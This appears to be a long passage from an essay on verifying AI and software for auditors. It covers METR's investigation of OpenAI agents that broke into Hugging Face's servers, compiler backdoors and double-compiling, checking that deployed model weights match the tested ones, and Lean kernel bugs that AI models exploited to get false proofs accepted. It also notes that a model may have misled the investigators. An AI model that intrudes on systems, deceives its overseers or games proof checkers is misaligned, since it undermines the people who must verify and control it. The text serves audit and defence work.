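Conventional instruments may never have met Koskinen's standard either. A web browser, for example, is so large that perhaps nobody could take full responsibility for it. But somebody wrote each part and could in principle answer for it, which is not true of a neural network's weights.

A more promising reply is that people can take responsibility for a test without understanding the thing tested. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and the people who ran the trials could still answer for the trials. Similarly, the developers of an AI tool can vouch that it failed on 20 of the 500 known cases they tried. Koskinen seems right that they can't answer for what it will do on a case unlike those 500. An auditor who uses such a tool can record who tested it and on what, and treat herself as responsible for applying it to anything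 else.

### Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so a reader can apply Goldman's tests to it.

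The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Staff also answered their questions. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they asked how it had put the datasets together and pointed out gaps.

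The investigators still had to take a good deal on trust. OpenAI's staff collected the data, and METR acknowledges that a small part of the relevant activity was missing from it. The investigators couldn't run the internal model that was mainly responsible, and had only OpenAI's statement that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, and excluded its own inquiry and its plans for preventing another attack from their review. It published a separate report, which they didn't see in advance or check.

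The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of it to AI systems, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), an article on the technology news site TNW, notes that a version of this model had taken part in the attack and that the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. This is a weaker incentive than a fee, since the investigators used it for the inquiry itself. The hope of being invited back may be a stronger one. To its credit, METR states that it knew it risked discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission gives readers a reason to rely more on the report's damaging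 findings than on its gentler phrasing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and it stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is useful because readers can learn whether a redaction matters without learning what was redacted, though they still have to take METR's word for it.

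Other evaluators face the same pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The article also compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

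One remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would select the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. A fund would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess, though its managers would need protection from the companies that contributed. A company could also pay its share and still refuse to show the assessors what they needed.

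More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 about money, access and publication. Jefferson Public Radio reported that they wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. METR did not have full editorial control over its investigation, because OpenAI had the final say on what non-public information appeared.

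On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would follow its rival Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The plan is to embed them in the company. An embedded evaluator can ask for another dataset on the day she notices a gap, which would have helped METR's team. But she may also come to share the assumptions of the people she sees every day. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors who work with a single company, as some countries require for financial auditors.

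### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. All three suspected that the stated reasons were pretexts. In a public letter, they warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly.

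OpenAI's account is quite different. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which the company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter had described, but did not say what it was. It said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

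A layperson can't tell much about who is right in this dispute, because both sides have an interest in being believed and neither has published the records that would settle it. The blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers. By Goldman's standard, their agreement adds little evidence, because most of them had read the same few public statements. The two accounts may also be partly compatible, since a person whose job is to talk to investigators could break a rule about what to tell them, especially if the rule was vague.

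The dispute matters to auditors whichever account is right. They often depend on employees to tell them which records exist, and an employee who fears for her job may answer only the exact question she is asked. Before an audit starts, the auditor can ask the company to state in writing what its staff may tell her and who decides doubtful cases. This protects the staff and makes a real breach easier to recognise.

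### What the law can add

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state if they check whether a company's controls comply with California law. They may not take work if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The registration rule was due to start in 2029, but Newsom later ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

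The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, although an audit can help reduce the company's legal liability. An inquiry like METR's, into what a set of agents did and why, might not count as a covered audit.

The federal approach relies on voluntary promises. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that later dropped its auditor would apparently break no law.

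In November 2026, California published recommendations for a stricter AI safety framework, drawn up with four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that they would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license auditors and could withdraw the licences of those who lacked independence or skill. Under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, and would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills until December.

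If the state assigned the work, an auditor would have less reason to please the company she was examining. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan worries that voluntary testing can be a performance to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. They could both be right, in which case much depends on how precisely the law specifies what access auditors get and which tests they run.

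The licensing agency would also have to judge experts whose work its own staff might not understand. It could learn something from certificates and references, but it could learn more by testing each applicant on several models with faults it already knew about and a few with no faults it knew of.

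## Checking that a program matches its source code

An expert's opinion of a program is useful only if the program she examined is the one that people run. In ordinary software, the file she reads is usually different from the file that runs. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that a trained person can read. A processor can't run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, a long series of numbers that stand for very simple instructions. For example, a compiler might turn "total = price + tax" into four instructions that fetch one number, fetch the other, add them and store the result.

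Suppose the auditor has read all 300 lines of the grading program for the contract law test and found nothing wrong. The computer that marked the answers ran the executable, which she hasn't read, so her verdict depends on the compiler. The compiler is also an executable she hasn't read, and it was produced by an earlier compiler.

### What the source code can leave out

In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, looked for weaknesses in Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. One danger was that somebody might alter an executable directly and leave the source code unchanged. A customer could remove the alteration by recompiling the whole system from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source code for this purpose. But Karger and Schell pointed out that an altered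 compiler could put the alteration back during each recompilation, and could copy its own alteration into new versions of the compiler.

To test whether anyone would notice a hidden change, they also planted a harmless one in the copy of Multics that its developers used at MIT, and Honeywell distributed the change to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, although the report contained a hint. An odd error message during a security audit at General Motors revealed it.

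Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later showed that an altered compiler works in practice. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), described a C compiler that added a secret way to log in when it compiled Unix's login program. Neither the login program's source code nor the compiler's contained any trace of this, so reading both in full would not have revealed it.

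Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could trust any software, since even Thompson had not designed the processor his programs ran on. He also suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program may be more important than trusting a statement that it contains nothing hidden.

That advice is easier to follow, but honest authors can pass on a bad program without knowing it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the website of a computer scientist who has long studied the problem, collects several cases. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. An auditor who interviewed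 the developers would probably have been reassured, because they had done nothing wrong.

Wheeler thinks people can't avoid trusting one another, and that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check. He has developed a way to check compilers.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out in detail an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. The method tests whether a compiler's executable, A, matches its published source code, S. In the simplest case, the makers of A used it to compile itself from S, and the checker does the following:

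1. Compile S with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile S with a different compiler, T. Call the result X.
3. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

Step 1 works like the control in an experiment. It often fails because many organisations don't record every setting and library used to build their executables. But an altered compiler can pass Step 1, so the checker still has to do the other steps.

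X will not be identical to A, because two compilers rarely translate the same source code into the same instructions. But T compiled X from S, so X does what S describes, and A should too. X and A should therefore produce the same output when they compile the same source code.

Suppose somebody writes a manual in English with exact rules for turning English into Latin, and translators put the manual into French and German. The two translations look different, but readers who follow either one should turn the same English page into the same Latin. If the French version has an extra rule, the Latin will differ on any page where that rule applies. The double compilation uses the manual itself as the page. If A contains something that is not in S, X will lack it, so Y will lack it too and the comparison will fail.

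Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that a match means A corresponds to S, under certain assumptions. T, the computers, the comparison program and the process used to obtain the files must contain nothing that would affect this test. T must also interpret the language of S as its authors intended, including any nonstandard features.

He also proved that a compiler that has not been tampered with will match if it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Compilers that make random choices or include the time in their output can fail the test even if nobody has tampered with them. So although a match is strong evidence that a compiler corresponds to its source code, a mismatch is only a reason to investigate.

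Wheeler tried the method on TinyCC, a small C compiler; on a small Lisp compiler and a maliciously corrupted version of it; and on GCC, a very large compiler used in industry. The method exposed the corrupted compiler and revealed an ordinary defect in how TinyCC handled some 8-bit numbers. With GCC, many attempts failed that should have worked, and Wheeler and a colleague had to trace the causes, which included an obsolete command format. An auditor who plans to use the method should allow plenty of time to investigate innocent mismatches.

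T can be slow, lack most of the usual features and even contain malicious code, as long as it compiles S correctly. T could hide an alteration in A only by introducing the same alteration.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs, so one might worry that A and T would contain the same alteration more often than expected. Wheeler replies that two programmers may well make the same mistake over a difficult rule, but are extremely unlikely to invent the same elaborate alteration by accident. He seems right about accidents, but T could have inherited the alteration if its makers once compiled it with A, so the checker should find out where T came from. She can also choose T after she receives A, in which case whoever altered A would have needed to alter every compiler she might pick.

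A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the executable, so somebody still has to read the source. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting usage-tracking calls into the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his method would not typically detect such additions.

### Building the same file in several places

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same instructions gets exactly the same file. Several people can then compile a program on their own computers and compare their results with the file the company distributes. This would expose tampering with a company's build system that left its source code unchanged, as in the attack on the software company SolarWinds.

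The makers of Tails, an operating system designed for privacy, publish instructions for checking their releases in this way. The messaging company Telegram offers a similar check for its apps, which was still somewhat experimental in early 2021. The check was especially awkward on iPhones, because Apple encrypts even free apps and users can't access the executable without bypassing the phone's restrictions. The problem is access rather than technique, and an AI auditor will often face it too.

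Reproducible builds can't reveal an alteration in a compiler that all the builders use. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, tried to reduce this risk by compiling Mes on three systems (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with TinyCC as well. Every result was identical. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of his method on an executable by anyone but himself, but he gave it limited weight because the three systems shared many components and all used some version of GCC.

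### A seed of 357 bytes

Mes is also part of a different answer to Thompson. Programmers can start from a program small enough to read and build everything else from source code, rather than check a large compiler. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), the developers of Guix, a system usually run on Linux, describe how they did this.

Guix used to start from roughly 250 megabytes of ready-made executables that its users had to accept as they were. Reading them at one byte per second would take more than eight years. By 2023, a chain of more than 22,000 software packages started from a 357-byte program, which a person could read in about six hours even at a minute per byte.

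The program, called hex0, reads pairs of characters such as "58" and writes the bytes they stand for, ignoring any comments. This lets someone write a program as a list of numbers with an explanation beside each one. The builders use hex0 to make a slightly more capable tool, then use each tool to make the next until they have a compiler for a simple form of C. That compiler builds Mes, which includes about 5,000 lines of C. Mes then compiles TinyCC, which the builders use to produce an old version of GCC and eventually newer ones.

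Thermometer makers also used each crude instrument to make a better one, but the seed has to be right from the start because an alteration in it could pass up the whole chain. One person can read the seed but not the source code of all 22,000 packages. For most of the chain, a user therefore still depends on other people having read the source, though no longer on executables that nobody could easily read.

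The chain also left out some of the software that ran during the builds. Guile, a 25-megabyte program more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, controlled the builds of the first packages. The builds ran on the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, which Guix described as a daunting task still ahead. Changes in other software had also made the work harder. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building a basic Linux library has required Python since 2018.

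Wheeler lists a C toolchain, described by Laurent Huberdeau in January 2026, that starts from the standard Unix command interpreter. Different teams have written versions of this interpreter, so someone checking a program could run the toolchain on two or three of them and compare the results.

The processor that runs all this software can also be sabotaged. Thompson warned that hidden code is harder to detect in lower-level programs, and thought that a well-installed fault in microcode, the instructions inside the processor, would be almost impossible to find. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor. The alteration could be as small as a single gate, one of the basic switching elements on a chip, and one employee at a chip factory could plant it.

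Wheeler believes his method could apply to hardware if someone could tell whether two chips are the same. Files are easy to compare bit by bit, but comparing chips requires images of microscopic structures. An X-ray technique reported in 2019 may eventually produce such images for a whole chip without damaging it. There is also a legal obstacle, because firms that license out parts of a chip's design often forbid the manufacturer to find out what is in them. For now, it is easier to repeat a compilation on two processors of different makes, because a planted fault would have to affect both in the same way to go unnoticed.

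### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An AI model has no source code in the ordinary sense, since nobody wrote its weights. The auditor can still try to verify that the weights she tested are the ones used to answer customers.

She can start with a hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the code completely, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same code. If she puts the hash in her report, anyone with another copy of the weights can check whether it is identical to hers.

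But an outsider normally has no other copy and sees only the answers the company's servers send back. The company can tell her the hash of the file on those servers, but she would have to trust that it is correct. The same weights can also behave differently with different hidden instructions or filters, so she should record these in her report too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper about how rival governments could check such claims about one another. It had not been peer reviewed. It deals with operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, but some of the methods would also suit an auditor.

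One method is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces signed records of its own work. Secure boot ensures that the chip runs only approved system software. The chip also holds a secret key that its owner can't read, and uses it to sign messages. It could sign a certificate stating that a specific model produced a specific answer from a specific input. The auditor would check the signature and confirm that the certificate identifies the model she tested. Limited versions of such certificates already exist.

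Relying on these certificates means trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer, and assuming that nobody has extracted the key. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair hardware faults after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

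The auditor could also rerun a random sample of the model's answers on a computer she controls, using the weights she tested. The company would need to keep a record of the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose the company secretly uses another model for 5% of its answers, and a rerun always reveals the difference. If she checks 60 answers, the chance that she misses every substitution is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the company substitutes only 1% of the answers, the chance is about 55%, and she would have to check about 300 to reduce it to 5%.

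An honest rerun may still give a slightly different answer, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. She has to control this variation or decide beforehand how much to accept, and if she accepts too much, a very similar substitute could pass. The company could also leave the substituted answers out of its records. She can guard against this by buying access as an ordinary customer and rerunning her own prompts. For claims about how a company trained a model, Baker and colleagues warn that the company might report results it never computed, and that detecting this takes further tests.

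Even perfect checks on the machines a company declares would not reveal a second set of machines running something else. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job. The table gives part of what each layer would do and what it rests on:

| Layer | What the checkers would do | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Read signed certificates of what each chip ran | The chip's makers, and a key that stays secret |
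| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Taps that nobody has altered, and data the checkers can decrypt |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use with the declared work, and rerun samples of it | Good estimates of the power needed, and separate trusted chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff see the company's claims and report false ones | Someone who knows of the deception being willing to report it |
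| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what people say | Staff being unable to lie convincingly together |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | The agencies' skill, and their honesty towards other countries |

Baker and colleagues think a company or government could probably get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. The other three could start much sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

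Those three depend on how many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A government that tampered with its chips would also need people to do it, so whistleblowers could help protect the technical layers. But a company might need only a few employees to put a different model on its servers, and it may need fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering.

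An auditor working for a single client can't install taps in a data centre or call on an intelligence service, but she can at least talk to the engineers who copy the weights onto the servers and ask two of them separately to calculate the hash in front of her. If the company refuses, and she has no signed certificates or reruns, her report should state that the company's word is her only evidence that its customers use the model she tested.

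## Checking proofs that are too long to read

An auditor who can't tell which model produced an answer can sometimes still check the answer, just as anyone can check the factors of 8,051 with a pencil. A mathematical proof is supposed to work the same way, because a reader who follows every step doesn't need to trust its author. But some proofs are far too long for anyone to follow. A program then has to check them, and the reader needs to know whether she can rely on that program.

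### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seem to be enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They first showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then showed, for each arrangement, that if four colours are enough for a certain smaller map, they are also enough for the map containing the arrangement. Four colours are enough for every smaller map, so they would be enough for this one too, which contradicts the assumption. The second stage took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody has worked through it by hand.

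The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". He thought a proof should be surveyable, so that a mathematician can go through it and grasp it as a whole. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's calculations, so people who accepted the theorem were relying on a computer, and they knew only from experience that computers work. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem was empirical, like knowledge in physics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, Simon being a genius among them. He thought we could accept "the computer says" and reject "Simon says" only because we have strong evidence that computers are reliable.

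Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make knowledge empirical. In his view, people have a default right to accept a message they understand if it seems to come from a rational source, unless they have a reason to doubt it. (Reid held a similar view about testimony.) A mathematician uses her eyes to read a computer's result, just as she does to read an ordinary proof. In both cases, seeing gives her access to the reasoning but is not part of what justifies the conclusion. Burge had already made a related point about memory. Someone near the end of a long proof relies on remembering that the earlier steps were correct, but few people would say this makes her conclusion empirical.

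Burge's reply is fairly convincing when nobody has reason to doubt the source. But programs often contain errors, so a careful reader needs evidence about the particular program. How much software she has to examine then matters more to her than whether philosophers would call her knowledge empirical. Checking by hand can miss errors too. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student, found a mistake in the part of the proof that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken had to repair it.

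In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof that Coq could check. Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs in a formal language and checks each step. Readers no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs or their hand-checking, but they had to trust Coq.

Proofs unrelated to maps have also grown longer. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues write in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that proofs are stretching the limits of what people can comprehend. AI systems now write proofs too. Anthropic's machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A person reading ten seconds a line without a break would need about four years to finish it.

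### A checker small enough to read

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one, so people can let a system they don't trust find the answer and then check it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that an error in that system can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass.

A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, which is roughly the claim that if a map built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a three-dimensional counterexample he had found with the help of the AI model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle, and other people posted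 checks in Lean, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that several independent mathematicians have since verified it too. None of them had to know how the model found the map, because they could do the algebra themselves.

When a proof is too long to read, the checker has to be a program. One standard for proof assistants is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began building one of the first proof checkers in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. A sceptic could read that program or write her own, so she wouldn't need to trust the rest of the proof assistant, however large or unreliable it was.

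In Lean, the small program is called the kernel. Lean treats each statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose a user wants to prove "if A and B, then B and A". She can submit the function

(a, b) → (b, a)

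which takes a pair and swaps its two parts. The kernel checks it as follows:

1. The input is a proof of "A and B", so a is a proof of A, and b is a proof of B.
2. The output should be a proof of "B and A", so its first part should be a proof of B. The first part is b, which is correct.
3. The second part should be a proof of A. It is a, which is also correct, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If she had submitted (a, b) → (a, b), the kernel would have rejected it because it has a proof of A where a proof of B is needed. This check does not depend on what A and B are about, or on how she thought of the function.

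People don't write long proofs in this form. They give Lean higher-level commands called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble the object. A faulty tactic may waste a user's time, but the kernel still checks whatever it produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to construct elements of Lean's logical language.

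An older design gets the same protection without storing proofs. Lawrence Paulson's history *50 years of proof assistants* describes Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system whose programming language allowed only the kernel's rules of inference to create objects of type "theorem". Since every such object had to come from those rules, the computer could discard the proof steps to save memory. But this leaves a sceptic with no finished proof to run through her own checker.

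A very simple checker makes long proofs even longer, because it accepts only tiny steps. Jared Davis's thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, addresses this with eleven levels of checker. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to vet by reading it. Each higher level accepts larger steps. Davis used Level 11, without trusting it, to find proofs that any statement a higher level accepts also has a Level 1 proof. He then translated these proofs so that Level 1 could check the one about Level 2, Level 2 could check the one about Level 3, and so on. Someone who trusts Level 1 therefore has a reason to trust Level 11. This resembles building a compiler up from a 357-byte seed, except that each stage comes with a proof that the next is sound.

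### Four levels of checking in Lean

Users seldom run the kernel by itself, so they also rely on the software that passes proofs to it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead, and it treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

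| Check | What it adds | What the user still relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue double ticks in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of this theorem, or an honest mistake in a tactic | Honest authors of every imported library, and no false axioms |
| A list of the axioms used | Catches unfinished proofs and extra assumptions in earlier results | Honest authors of every imported library |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches code that adds a theorem without the kernel's approval | Authors who are not very skilled at cheating |
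| Comparator, with an outside checker | Catches deliberate cheating, and faults that only some of the checkers have | Five assumptions |

The second check is necessary because Lean has a command, "sorry", that lets a user leave a step unproved until later. The blue ticks can appear beside a theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry". That gap shows up in the list of axioms, which should normally contain only three standard ones.

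Some proofs also run compiled code to do a large calculation, and the kernel accepts the answer without repeating the work. Lean's compiler then becomes part of the trusted base, which is all the layers that a verdict depends on. These calculations appear in the list of axioms too, and the outside checkers can't check them.

Comparator is designed for cases such as prize competitions, where someone has a strong motive to cheat. A person first writes the theorem in a file that the proof's author can't alter. The tool then builds the proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, exports it, and replays it through Lean's kernel, an outside checker or both. It also confirms that the proof is of the theorem in the file. Even then, the manual lists five assumptions that remain:

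- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator itself works correctly.
- The sealed-off part of the computer is secure.
- No single fault affects all the checkers at once.
- The theorem in the file is the one the user meant.

The evidence for the first of these is good but incomplete. Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if ordinary set theory, with some additional assumptions about very large infinities, is consistent. But Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that this result doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, which has new features. He also reports an error in a technical part of his earlier work, so several theorems about Lean's logic are now only conjectures. He believes they are true and that the consistency result survives by another route.

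### The faults of 2026

A checker is unsound if it accepts a proof of a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction in these systems, so a cheat could use one accepted falsehood to prove any statement. In March 2026, people working with an AI model found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, the system Gonthier had used for the four-colour theorem. Rocq had contained such faults before, and Carneiro says they were one reason Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel.

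On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already subvert the check in cruder ways. The bug did not affect anyone who used comparator.

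The next case was more serious. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with an AI's help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

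In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian posted long extracts from the developers' account. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the "disproof" to a missing check in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Bailey's checker, nanoda, made the check missing from Lean's kernel but lacked a different one. Kumar's proof took something that nanoda would wrongly accept and put it in the place that Lean failed to inspect. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and it had been fixed about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

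Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. He was partly seeking publicity. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that his company uses Candle, a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The post also says that anyone who reviewed the "disproof", including the AI model Claude, could see that it was cheating. But its author offers to bet that within a year some false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

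Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected more such cases. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote, in a comment quoted in a security notice on Openwall (2026). On 21 August his team released repairs for several more faults, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes. Four of them show how varied the problems were:

| Fault | Outside checkers | Repair |
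| --- | --- | --- |
| The kernel reused earlier comparisons in a way that made its answers depend on their order | Nanoda rejected the false proofs | A simpler record of past comparisons |
| The kernel used too weak a test of whether an expression was a statement | Nanoda accepted the false proof too | A stricter test |
| Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, sometimes gave wrong results | Checkers that don't use GMP catch the errors | A newer version of GMP, and a limit on the size of numbers |
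| A counter used in managing memory could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free | Nanoda was not affected | A guard against the overflow |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the first of these using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different false proofs from it. OpenAI's models also produced a false proof that used the weak test in the second row.

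In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed that the blue ticks can mislead even when the kernel is working. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) displays the ticks beside a short, meaningless proof of the theorem. Trail of Bits found the fault in a function that extracts part of a text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed it in the next test version.

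### Whether small kernels are still worth having

These faults seem to count against the idea that a small kernel is a safe place to stop checking. Paulson acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In August, two independently written checkers accepted the same false proof. The trusted base also turned out to include software few mathematicians would have thought of, such as a counter for managing memory.

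But most of the kernel faults were in code that went beyond a minimal kernel. Carneiro reported that nobody had ever found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. He wrote in 2024 that features added to Lean 4 for performance had introduced bugs, and he named three such features: arithmetic with large numbers, nested inductive types and primitive projections. The Collatz "disproof" exploited nested inductive types in Lean's kernel and projections in nanoda. The August faults involved projections and the library for large numbers. This is quite good evidence that kernels should be smaller, even if that makes them slower, but weaker evidence against relying on kernels at all.

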